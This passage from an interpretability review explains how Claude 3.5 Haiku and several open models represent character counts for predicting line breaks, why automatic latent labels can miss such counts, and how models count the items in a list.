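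## Counting characters in a line of text: Claude 3.5 Haiku

The plural latents in the first layers of Pythia-70M depend on one word at a time, but a count has to build up over many words. The best-documented example is counting the characters in a line. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, from the lengths of individual tokens to the predicted line break.

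The study uses a crosscoder with 10 million latents rather than a plain sparse autoencoder. A crosscoder works in much the same way but reads from or writes to several layers at once, so a single latent can represent a property that persists across layers. We can interpret its latents' tuning curves like those of a sparse autoencoder.

### Eight characters left for a ten-character word

The main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. Its unfinished last line ends in "called", and the natural next word is "aluminum". The line has 42 characters, which leaves room for eight, but "aluminum" takes up ten with the space before it and the full stop after it. A line break should come next, and Claude gives it a probability of 0.79.

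To predict a line break, the model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the line width, the difference between them, and the length of the next word, which it has not yet written. None of these numbers appears in the input. The model receives each token as an integer that does not indicate how many characters the token contains. It has to infer the width limit from the earlier lines, where each break shows that the words before it fitted and the next one did not.

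Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Claude predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line. Rewrapping also helps with the confound test because it moves the same word to different positions. "Called" can be at character 10 in one version and character 90 in another, so a latent that tracks position in the line cannot simply be responding to the word.

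### Ten latents with overlapping ranges

The researchers began with an attribution graph, a map of which latents raise or lower which others on a single prompt. Two of the latents active on "called" seemed to respond to character counts of 35–55 and 45–65. These ranges are approximate, since the actual count at "called" is 42, just outside the second. To find more such latents, the researchers averaged every latent's activation at each character count. Ten latents in the early layers had smooth tuning curves that varied a lot with the count.

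These ten latents form a tiling in which two latents are active at most counts. The ranges get wider as the count rises.

Two neighbouring latents together can identify a count much more precisely than either one's range suggests. Gurnee and colleagues report that the neighbours' activations follow a sinusoidal pattern, one falling as the other rises. In an idealized version, latent A peaks at a count of 45, latent B peaks at 55, and each reaches zero at the other's peak.

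| Count | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 47 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 49 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 51 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 55 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If a and b are the two activations, the count is

n = 45 + 10 × arctan(b / a) / 90°

Activations of 0.81 for latent A and 0.59 for latent B give an angle of about 36°, which corresponds to a count of 49. Latent A has the same activation at a count of 41, but the other active latent there would be the one before A, not B. The active pair therefore gives the approximate count, which the relative strength of the two activations refines.

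The real representation is noisier than this. The researchers trained probes on the activations after layer 1 to pick the right count out of 150 possible values, and the probes were typically off by five characters, or about one token. That is too coarse for the "aluminum" example, where the word overruns the line by only two characters. The representation becomes more precise over the next few layers.

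Crosscoders of other sizes had latents with very similar ranges, apart from some splitting by line width, so the tiling doesn't seem to be specific to one dictionary.

### A curve in six dimensions

The ten latents approximate a continuous curve. For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens at that count. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, which form something like a helix when projected onto the first three. When the team rebuilt the vectors from the ten latents alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions. The 95% figure applies only to the averages, in which most differences unrelated to the count have cancelled out.

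Neighbouring counts are close together on the curve, so the representation passes the order test. But it isn't obvious why the model would need six dimensions for a quantity that only goes up and down. A linear probe, which reads a single direction, predicts the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, that R² corresponds to a typical error of about five characters, so a single direction may not be precise enough.

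One dimension is too few to keep the counts distinct. To tell 42 from 43 despite noise, the model must keep their vectors at least a distance δ apart. On a straight line, count 150 would then be at least 149δ from count 1, so some vectors would have to be far longer than others. Transformers also rescale vectors before each layer uses them, which squeezes the long end of the line together. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length.

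The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them after a linear transformation of each. If each quantity were represented along a single direction, the result would grow with their product. A count of 45 would give 2,250 in a 50-character line and 6,750 in a 150-character line, though only the first line is nearly full. No threshold on the product would pick out the nearly full lines. If the quantities lie on curves, the model can rotate one to line up with the other, so the result is largest when they match.

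At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own dimension, at right angles to the others. This would use 150 dimensions of a residual stream that must also hold the topic, the syntax and everything else. Like a local code, it would lose the order of the counts, so an error could turn 42 into 143 as easily as into 43.

### Ringing

Packing 150 values into six dimensions makes the similarity between count 42 and other counts fall below zero as the distance between them grows, then become positive again further away. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after a similar effect in signal processing. It appears in the average vectors, in the probes and in the directions of the ten latents.

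They explain it with a simplified case in which the values lie on a circle and each should resemble only its near neighbours. That is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps only a constant and two waves, each of which takes up two dimensions. If all of these contribute equally, the similarity between two points separated by an angle θ is

s(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

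This is 1 at 0°, 0 at 72°, about −0.25 at 104°, 0 again at 144° and 0.2 at 180°. Faster waves would have cancelled the dip and the rebound, but five dimensions are too few to include them. The real curve is close to this construction. Waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as that number of directions can.

A simulation gave a similar result without assuming any waves. The team placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing.

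Ripples are therefore a sign that many ordered values share a few dimensions, but they don't show that a model is counting. Similar curves appear for colours, dates and the years of the twentieth century. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) instead explains some of these curves by how often words appear together in text. If that frequency depends only on the interval between two years, the main directions of variation in the years' embeddings will be waves. This explanation is less natural for the character count, because no particular word stands for "42 characters into the line".

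### Adding up token lengths

The count begins in the token embeddings, which contain each token's length. Different latents in the first layer respond to short, medium and long words, with some overlap. Several common tokens activate none of these latents, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that latents for the individual tokens have absorbed the length feature.

Attention heads in the first two layers then combine these lengths. Each of the main heads attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. The attention remaining on the line break therefore roughly measures how many tokens have passed. The head converts this into characters using an average token length and corrects the result if the tokens it attends to are unusually short or long.

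L0H1, a head in the first layer, attends to the line break for about four tokens and then to the previous four to eight tokens. The table shows which counts it promotes.

| L0H1 attends to | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| The line break | Promotes 5–20, suppresses 30–80 |
| Earlier tokens of average length | Promotes about 40 |
| Earlier tokens of under 4 characters | Promotes 10–35, suppresses counts above 40 |
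| Earlier tokens of 5 or more characters | Suppresses 10–35, promotes counts above 40 |

The default of 40 comes from about eight tokens of five characters each, including spaces. When the head splits its attention between the line break and other tokens, its output mixes these effects.

The output of each head in the first layer lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs of several heads with different offsets are added together. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Using eleven heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97, partly because heads in the second layer can also refine the first layer's estimate. The researchers left the feedforward layers out of this account because attention affected the count about four times as much as they did.

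Claude's method is closer to estimating a distance from the number of steps and the length of a stride than to adding one for every character. This is relevant to the web address latents in GPT-2 Small, which could have been tracking either characters or tokens. In Claude, the number of tokens gives a first estimate, and the correction for token length moves it towards the number of characters.

### Matching the count to the line width

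The tokens for line breaks carry a second count, the width of the line that has just ended. This count has its own latents, which also tile the range, and a partly different set of attention heads computes it. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest width or an average weighted toward recent lines.

Boundary heads compare the current character count with the line width. In any attention head, the current token supplies a query vector and each earlier token a key vector, and the head attends most where query and key match. In boundary heads, the query contains the current count, and the key at the last line break contains the line width. In the "aluminum" prompt, the strongest match was between a latent for a current count of 35–50 characters and one for a previous line of 40–60 characters.

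A simplified version shows how the match works. Suppose that the model places both quantities on a circle, with 2° for every character, and that the head rotates the current count i forward by eight characters. Its match with line width k is then

cos(2° × (k − i − 8))

A count of 42 matches a width of 50 perfectly, and a count of 92 matches a width of 100 just as well, so one rotation works for every width.

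However, a single circle gives a very broad peak. At a count of 20 in a 50-character line, the match is still cos 44°, or 0.72, although 30 characters remain. If we add two more circles, with 4° and 6° per character, and average the three matches, the match at 20 falls to 0.03 and the match at 42 stays perfect. Three circles take up six dimensions. The example shows how extra dimensions can narrow the peak, although Claude's curve is not exactly a set of three circles.

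The team measured this rotation by comparing probes for the count with probes for the line width. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the two sets peaks at only about 0.25, where the count equals the width. After the boundary head's transformations, the peak rises to nearly 1 and occurs where the width is slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such structure. Ringing remains after the rotation and produces some false matches, but the softmax, which converts matches into shares of attention, keeps their effect small.

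One boundary head's output indicates that the end of the line is near, but not exactly how near. The output rises and falls, so it is similar with 5 characters left and with 17. Claude has boundary heads in groups of about three, each with a different offset. In the group that Gurnee and colleagues describe, one head's output varies most when 0–10 or 15–20 characters remain, another's when 10–20 remain, and a third's when 5–15 remain. Their summed outputs form a curve along which the values for characters remaining are evenly spaced. Two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variance. The character count takes more dimensions to represent, probably because its range is much longer.

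### Whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the network, latents respond to the approaching end of the line regardless of which word comes next. Later latents also depend on the next word, and one of them is active only when that word would not fit. On the "aluminum" prompt, this latent's two largest inputs are a latent that promotes "aluminum" and one that responds to the approaching end of the line. It makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other latents suppress the break when the next word only just fits.

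The underlying comparison is simple. If i characters remain and the next word needs j, it fits when

i − j ≥ 0

For "aluminum", i is 8 and j is 10, so the result is −2. To see how the model could compute this, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations about 90% of the way through the network for every value of i and j. The two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so each combination has its own position, and a plane can separate combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

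On real text, the plane predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning it would rank a position followed by a break above one that isn't 91% of the time. Some errors come from using only three dimensions, and others occur because Claude cannot always predict the next word.

The plane accounts for only part of the line-break decision. Claude doesn't seem to take the probability of every word that is too long for the line and transfer it to the line break, although a model could do this in principle. When the researchers removed the line breaks from a prompt, Claude's next-word predictions differed considerably from those in the wrapped version. They also didn't work out how Claude handles words made of several tokens, or cases where a short word and a long word are both plausible.

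### Replacing one count with another

The evidence so far does not show that Claude uses the character count. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the main directions that represent the count from an early layer. Claude's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. If the count directions also carried other information, removing them should have made Claude noticeably worse at predicting ordinary words too.

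A second experiment changed the count without removing it. On the "aluminum" prompt, the team replaced the average vector for the true count of 42 with the average vector for another count c:

x′ = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this in three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens, "also" and "called", because both feed into the later computation. They gave "also" a count six lower than "called" to keep the two consistent. "Aluminum" fits in a 50-character line only if the count is at most 40, so the hypothesis predicts a line break if the count is above 40 and "aluminum" otherwise.

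Replacing the count changed whether Claude broke the line, and changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough. This intervention is much more specific than most interventions on number latents. It sets one quantity to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the vector alone, and the outcome depends on how that quantity compares with two others. In similar experiments on the number of characters remaining, removing the two dimensions that hold this quantity mainly affected the prediction of line breaks, and substituting other values changed the probability of a break on the "aluminum" prompt.

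The interventions were on the subspace rather than on each of the ten latents, so the evidence that the latents themselves have these effects is less direct. Together they reconstruct the curve almost completely, and the attribution graph connects them to the later latents. The tiling could be tested in the same way by setting latents A and B to their values for 35 and checking whether "aluminum" now fits.

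Token count may also confound the replacement. Tokens at character 20 tend to be about five tokens into the line, while those at character 60 are further along. The average vectors therefore differ in token count as well as character count, and substituting one for another may change both.

### Character pairs that disrupt the count

If the heads measure lines from the last line break, another apparent starting point should disrupt the measurement. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that on other text, some of these heads also attend to the symbol "@@". Programming tools use this symbol in lists of changes between two versions of a file, where it makes sense to measure a line from somewhere other than its beginning.

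The team inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt while keeping the length of the line the same. The heads then split their attention between the line break and "@@", and Claude no longer predicted the break properly. The team tested 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately and left it as the top prediction. A few, including ">>", "}}", "||" and "@@", had a much larger effect, and most of these are common in code or as separators. Sequences that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

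The result is good evidence for the mechanism because it came from a prediction about particular heads, but it does not prove that distraction caused every failure. A sequence such as "}}" also suggests that the text is code, where lines end for different reasons, and this could make a line break less probable even if the count were still correct. Reading the count from the six-dimensional curve after each insertion would help separate the two explanations.

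The researchers call these insertions visual illusions, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make one line look longer than another. They found a similar effect when they asked Claude which of two texts was shorter. If the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, Claude chose the alternative as the shorter one, whatever the order of the options.

### Widening ranges in models and brains

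The ten latents cover wider ranges as the count increases, which resembles how brains represent number. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes neurons in humans, monkeys and birds that each respond most to a particular number of dots. Those that respond most to larger numbers have broader tuning curves. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* reports the same pattern at a larger scale in brain scans, where it appeared in every number map of every participant.

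Gurnee and colleagues draw a closer comparison with place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are active when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. The character count resembles a position on a track, and the ten latents divide up the line much as place cells divide up a room. Claude's boundary latents respond at a set distance from the end of the line, as neurons called boundary cells respond at a set distance from a wall.

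The widening differs slightly in place cells. *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population* reports recordings in which the area covered by each cell grew with distance from the nearest wall. On a track with two ends, the largest areas should therefore be in the middle, as the model in *Bayesian Integration of Information in Hippocampal Place Cells* also predicts. The count latents, however, keep widening along the line because they measure distance only from its start. Claude represents the distance from the other end separately, as the number of characters remaining.

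Similar tuning curves can also have different causes. In Claude, one likely cause is accumulated error. If each token adds an independent error to the estimate, the total error grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a line four times as long would have twice the error. Under Weber's law, which describes the number neurons well, it would have four times the error. Comparing the widths of the ten ranges with these two predictions would show whether Claude's tuning curves resemble those of number neurons in more than general shape.

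Another possible cause is that high counts are rarer in text, as with the higher ordinals in Gemma-2-2b. Fewer lines reach character 140 than character 10, so a crosscoder could learn broader latents for high counts even if Claude represented every count equally well. The supervised probes' ranges also widen at higher counts, so the crosscoder is probably not the source of the whole effect. But the probes' training text also had fewer examples of high counts.

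### What the count measures and where Claude uses it

The character count does well on four of the five tests. Its order is clear, the rewrapped text removes the most obvious confounds, replacing the count changes the output, and Claude compares the count with two other quantities to make a prediction. The main remaining confound is the number of tokens. Comparing lines that reach the same character count after different numbers of tokens would test for it, as with the web addresses.

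The result is narrowest on the format test. The ten latents respond to the number of characters since the last line break. There is no evidence that they respond to the numeral "42", the words "forty-two" or a list of 42 names, and breaking lines does not require linking these formats. Human number maps are somewhat more general. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* found maps for both seen and heard quantities, although the maps for sounds were much smaller.

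Claude also has latents for the row and column numbers of a table, and the probes for these show ringing too, so the same kind of curve appears for other counts. The model may build a similar arrangement for each quantity, or the counts may share some directions. Comparing the curves for table rows and characters, as Hu and colleagues did for numbers in different tasks, could distinguish these possibilities.

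Gurnee and colleagues traced the use of the count in only one task, predicting line breaks. They also found a related group of latents that record how much room was left when a line ended early. If a line stops with seven characters to spare, the next word probably needs more than seven, so the unused space helps to predict that word. The "@@" experiment with two pieces of text suggests that some of the same heads also affect explicit judgements of length, but the team did not show that the ten latents or the six-dimensional curve were responsible.

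One could test whether Claude can use the count for more than line breaking by replacing it on the last word of a line, then asking Claude how long the line is and checking whether the answer matches the new value. Other researchers cannot run this experiment on the same model because Claude's weights are not public, but work such as *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* has begun to look for the same curve in open models.

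## Character counts in open models and the labels given to their latents

Sinii and Balagansky tested whether open models represent character counts as Claude does in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication published in February 2026. They found a similar curve in most of the open models they tested, and latents in public autoencoders that peak at different points along a line of text. The labels that language models had written for these latents often did not describe this role.

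### Predicting line breaks

The researchers took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them into lines of up to 150 characters. At the end of each line, they checked whether the model's top prediction was a token containing a line break.

GPT-2 predicted between 12.3% and 19.7% of the line breaks, depending on model size. Gemma 2 models predicted 71.1% to 78.1%, and Gemma 3 models 63.9% to 75.1%. Pythia improved from 36.1% at 160 million parameters to 63.8% at 410 million. This measure ignores false alarms, so a model that predicted a line break after every word would score 100%.

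Size can't explain why Pythia-410M did so much better than GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters and scored 19.7%. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training text made the difference. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while Pythia's training text included fixed-width text such as source code, emails and court opinions. Even the smallest Pythia model, Pythia-70M, seems to have learned from this. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that sorted its skills into clusters and found that predicting line breaks in fixed-width text was one of the top 400. However, the two families also differ in their tokenizers and how they encode token positions. Training the same architecture with and without fixed-width text would isolate the effect of the data.

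### Reading the count from hidden states

The researchers then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of characters since the last line break. The table shows the best layer for each model. The last column converts R² into a typical error, assuming tokens are spread evenly along the line. Always guessing the middle of the line would give an error of about 43 characters.

| Model | Best layer | R² | Typical error, in characters |
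|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.744 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.724 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 |

The count is much less precise than in Claude, where a similar probe had an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. It is also most readable at a later layer, never one of the first two. Three directions capture 97.1% of the variance in the average vectors for the different counts in Llama, while it takes six to capture 95% in Claude. A curve with fewer bends separates neighbouring counts less well, which would fit the larger errors.

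A model with a more readable character count does not always predict line breaks better. The probe did slightly better on Pythia-160M than on Pythia-410M, although the smaller model predicted far fewer breaks. Gemma-3-4B had one of the worst probe results, yet every Gemma 3 model predicted at least 63.9% of the breaks. This could be because a model also needs the line width and the length of the next word, or because a linear probe can miss part of a count that lies along a curve.

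### Latents with peaks near 62 and 69 characters

To find latents for the count, Sinii and Balagansky used public autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, each at the layer where the probe had done best. They ranked the latents by the variance of their tuning curves:

V = (1/N) Σ (m(c) − m̄)²

Here m(c) is the latent's average activation at count c, m̄ is the mean of these averages, and N is the number of counts.

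Ranking latents by variance can find some that linear correlation would miss. Suppose a latent has an average activation of 1 at counts 65 to 84 and 0 elsewhere on a line with counts from 0 to 149. Its correlation with the count is exactly zero because its peak is in the middle, but its variance is about 0.12. A latent that rises steadily from 0 to 1 has a perfect correlation but a variance of only 0.08. However, ranking by variance favours strong latents, since doubling all of a latent's activations quadruples its variance. It could miss a weak latent with a very precise peak.

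In Llama, latent 126269 ranked fourth and peaks near 62 characters. In Gemma-2-9B, latent 44341 ranked fifth and peaks near 69. The peaks of the top 20 latents in each model cover almost the whole line, which suggests a tiling like Claude's. GPT-2's latents are less cleanly tuned and respond more towards the ends of the line.

The researchers also tested whether the chosen latents capture the whole curve. They projected the average vector for each count onto the space spanned by the latents' directions, then compared the result with the original curve. In Llama and Gemma-2-9B, the two curves nearly coincide in the first five principal components, but the gaps are larger in GPT-2. Random directions would not match the curve this closely, because 20 of them in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would keep only about 0.5% of a vector's squared length.

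However, a projection can give each direction any weight, including a negative one, while an autoencoder's activations are never negative. The match shows that the latents point in the right directions, but not that their activations encode the count accurately. Gurnee and colleagues ran a stricter test on Claude by rebuilding the curve from the latents' actual activations.

These latents do well on the order test, but the single line width is a serious confound. When every line has a limit of 150 characters, a latent that peaks at 62 could equally represent 88 characters remaining or a line that is about 41% full. Rewrapping the text at 100 characters would separate these possibilities. The peak should stay near 62 if the latent measures distance from the start, move to about 12 if it measures characters remaining, or to about 41 if it measures the proportion of the line filled.

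In the plane of its two main directions, Llama's curve makes one turn about every 155 characters, close to the length of the lines. It is also unclear whether this period is a fixed property of Llama's count or just a result of the range that the researchers plotted.

### Evidence beyond correlation

The replication included no interventions, so it shows where a count is readable but not whether the models use it. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide some causal evidence for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a small set of added weights to move the average vector for each character count towards its place on an idealized helix. The training did not reward correct line breaks.

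The model's line breaks nevertheless improved. Across widths of up to 300 characters, the training reduced the average error in the position of predicted breaks from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct output reduced it to 4.6. When the model had seen at least five earlier lines, the average errors of the two methods differed by only about 0.4 characters.

This links the count to line breaking, but the curve may not be the whole cause. When Todd and colleagues copied the sharpened representations into the original model, its performance did not improve as much, so the training must have had useful effects elsewhere in the network. They also targeted the whole curve, so the experiment doesn't show what individual latents do.

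Work on Gemma 3 4B makes it less likely that dictionary training creates the tiling. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders that imitate a single feedforward layer. At layer 20, they found eight latents with clean peaks at particular character counts. Seven of these each closely follow the tuning curve of a single neuron in the model, so the model's own neurons already tile the line by character count, at least in that layer.

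As with Claude, no one has yet intervened on individual latents. One could set Llama's latent 126269 and its neighbours to their values for a higher count and check whether the line breaks sooner. There is also no evidence that these latents pass the format test.

### Labels that miss a count

Sinii and Balagansky compared the latents' tuning curves with automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. They found that the labels often sounded plausible but only partly matched the latents' role in tracking position.

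Automatic labelling starts with a sample of text, such as the 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each (about 3.1 million tokens) that Neuronpedia used for one set of GPT-2 Small autoencoders. A labelling model such as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini receives passages that activate a latent, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the passages have in common.

Labelling a latent from excerpts works poorly when the latent tracks a character count, because the excerpts may have no word or topic in common. To recognize the pattern, the labelling model would have to find the last line break and count characters from there, which is impossible if the excerpt begins after the line break. Fixed-width text also tends to come from particular sources, so a latent for line position could easily get a label about code or legal documents.

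A latent in Gemma-2-27B has labels on Neuronpedia that would lead a reader to expect very different behaviour. One is "code file headers", while another describes a detector of line breaks. The labels come from different models and labelling methods.

People can have the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of latents in Claude that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but the differences between them were not obvious from the examples that activated them. The latents' roles became clear only when the team tested them on text wrapped at known widths.

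The choice of examples also affects the label. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, had a model label a latent in Gemma-2-2b several times, using five examples each time. One label was about the band Greta Van Fleet when all the examples came from the same text. Examples from different texts produced vague labels, including one that described "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Someone searching for latents that count listed items might think that label made the latent worth investigating.

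Some labels don't describe a latent at all. On Neuronpedia, for example, latent 39 in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small is labeled as a neuron that "did not activate for any tokens in the provided examples".

### Labels that mistake a word for a quantity

A label can also describe a quantity when the latent only detects a word. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 described latent 7250 in GPT-2 Small as "instances of numerical counts within text", while GPT-4o mini described it as occurrences of the word "Count". The autoencoder reads the residual stream before the first attention layer, so the latent can't distinguish Count Dracula from "Count the votes".

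The tokens that the latent promotes, including "Count", "counties" and "Duchess", support the narrower label. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score the next token, so at this stage the promoted tokens should closely resemble those that activate the latent. Latent 17581 is a similar case for the lower-case word "count", although GPT-3.5 described it on Neuronpedia as "numerical counts or quantities".

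The same mistake can occur with phrases. In layer 5, GPT-3.5 labelled latent 14227 "mentions of quantities or numbers", but its other label on Neuronpedia is the phrase "a bunch of". Latent 2868 in the same layer has one label about frequency or quantity in a comparison and another for the phrase "like many". Another latent on Neuronpedia has one label about a limited number of items and a second for the word "handful".

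Two labels can also agree without making clear what a latent encodes. On Neuronpedia, latent 5369 in layer 9 has labels about "the number of items" and "counting". It promotes "times", "calories", "servings", "people" and "gallons", which all commonly follow "how many", so it may indicate that someone is asking about a quantity without representing any particular amount.

Neuronpedia labels latent 5438 in layer 7 "numbers indicating quantities or groups of items". The tokens it promotes include "teenth", "fold", "some" and "peat", which can complete "fourteenth", "fourfold", "foursome" and "three-peat". It also promotes "finalists" and "pillars". This suggests that the latent is active on small number words and helps predict the next token.

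Promoted tokens are only indirect evidence of what activates a latent in these later layers. One could test latent 5438 directly by measuring its activation on "two finalists" to "nine finalists", then on the same phrases with digits. Equal activation across the different numbers would mean that the latent detects number words without encoding their values. For latent 5369, one could compare its activation on "how many calories" with its activation on "500 calories" and "900 calories".

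A good label must predict when a latent is inactive as well as when it is active. "Numerical counts" seems to fit latent 7250 if every example contains the word "Count", but it wrongly predicts that the latent will be active on "forty votes". Labels based only on a latent's strongest examples are not tested against text where the latent is inactive.

### Position in a sentence, paragraph or text

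Latents that are active on a large share of tokens can also encode position. Researchers have often suspected these "dense" latents are a by-product of training. Sun and colleagues studied those active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma-2-2b and found some that track distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.

They took 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens and measured how far the residual stream extended along each dense latent's direction. They calculated the rank correlations between this value and the distances from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. A latent counted as a position latent if any of these correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Sentence and paragraph latents were common before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole text appeared throughout the model.

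This method finds strength codes, but it would miss latent 126269 in Llama if the latent's rise before 62 characters cancelled out its fall afterwards. The results of the two searches are compatible, because the model could represent an approximate position in one direction and a more precise count in a tiling.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An autoencoder's activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a value that can be positive or negative. If their directions are exactly opposite and their activations are a and b, the value is a − b. One latent's tuning curve would then show only half of the code.

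Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a training artefact by removing the directions of all the dense latents from the activations and training a new autoencoder on the result. It learned far fewer dense latents than an autoencoder trained with the directions of the same number of other latents removed. The dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the model, although the researchers ran this experiment at layer 25, far from the layers with most of the sentence and paragraph latents.

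The position latents pass the order test only approximately, since with a correlation of 0.4, other factors could explain much of their activation. Sentence and paragraph position are also confounded, because a line break often follows a full stop. The researchers intervened on other kinds of dense latents but report only correlations for the position latents.

One of their checks does help identify what a latent measures. Latent 8680 in layer 5 is active at the beginnings of paragraphs, and adding line breaks purely for formatting did not change this. Claude's character count, by contrast, restarts at every line break. In ordinary text, both would correlate with the distance from the last line break.

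## Counting the items in a list

Counting the items in a list is the case closest to numerosity itself, and the one that autoencoder research has covered least. A literature search found no study that used sparse autoencoders or transcoders to examine how models count items. The evidence comes instead from linear probes and activation patching, which can show that a model stores a count and roughly where, but not whether any latent corresponds to that count.

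### CountScope

In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025), Hasani, Izadi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 lists of one to nine fruits. Some lists were uniform ("apple, apple, apple") and others were mixed ("apple, peach, fig"). The counting question came before or after the list.

The researchers built CountScope to read the count from a single item's activations. It is a short prompt that contains one placeholder item and asks how many items there are. They replace the placeholder's activations with those of an item from a longer list and check the model's answer. If the model outputs "six", the transplanted activations encoded the number six. CountScope has no parameters to train and detects only information that the model can turn into an answer, so it avoids the main weakness of linear probes.

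The table shows how often items in Qwen decoded as their own position in the list, as an average probability.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mixed list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Uniform lists pass the order test up to nine. In mixed lists, the pattern breaks down after about the fifth item, though Hasani and colleagues call it slightly weaker. The ninth fruit is more likely to decode as five than as nine.

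The model stores the total mainly in the last item's activations. Zeroing those activations lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.95 on average, while zeroing the whole question's activations lowered it by only 0.03. Larger counts take more layers to form. Small counts were readable by about layer 5 of Qwen's 28 layers, but a count of nine was not readable until about layer 16. Hasani and colleagues conclude that a model's depth limits how far it can count.

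### Carrying a count into another list

If the model keeps a running count, it should be possible to move that count to another list and have the model continue from there. Hasani and colleagues copied the activations of the last k items of a source list onto the first k items of a target list. The predicted answer is

r = N_source + N_target − k

Suppose the source has five apples, the target has four, and k is 2. The first two target items now hold the counts 4 and 5, so the other two should hold 6 and 7, and the answer should be 7 instead of 4.

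Hasani and colleagues report in their supplement that when the question came first and they copied two items, Qwen gave the predicted total an average probability of 0.82 and Llama 0.70. This is good evidence for the intervention test. It is also relevant to the use test, because the model adds the remaining items to a value that came from elsewhere.

Copying a single item did not work. The researchers score each intervention by how much it moves probability from the original answer r₀ to the predicted answer r:

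score = ½ [(rise in P(r)) + (fall in P(r₀))]

With one item, the score of 0.23 in Qwen came entirely from the original answer becoming less likely, since the predicted total had a probability of 0.00. Hasani and colleagues describe the counter as memoryless, meaning that each update depends only on the most recent count. The failure to produce the predicted total with one item suggests that the model also uses earlier items or the commas between them.

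The transfer also largely failed when the question came after the list. With two items copied, the predicted total had a probability of 0.10 in Qwen and 0.00 in Llama, although both models count uniform lists equally well in either order. They may count differently when the list comes first. A search for counting latents in ordinary lists, with no question before them, could therefore miss the mechanism.

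The answer isn't simply a copy of the last item's count, either. When the researchers replaced the final k items of one list with those of another, the answer tended to follow

r = max(N_source, N_target − k)

If the last apple from a list of eight replaces the last apple in a list of five, the model tends to answer 8. If the last apple from a list of three replaces the last in a list of seven, it tends to answer 6, because the sixth apple still holds the largest count. Hasani and colleagues infer that the model looks for the largest count in the list. This shortcut normally gives the right answer, because the largest count in an unaltered uniform list equals the total. But the evidence is uneven. With one item replaced and the question first, the score in Qwen was 0.54 when the source list was longer and 0.25 when it was shorter.

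### Items, commas and runs

In a uniform list, the number of items, the number of commas, the length in tokens and the position of the last item all increase together, so what looks like a count of items could be a measure of any of these.

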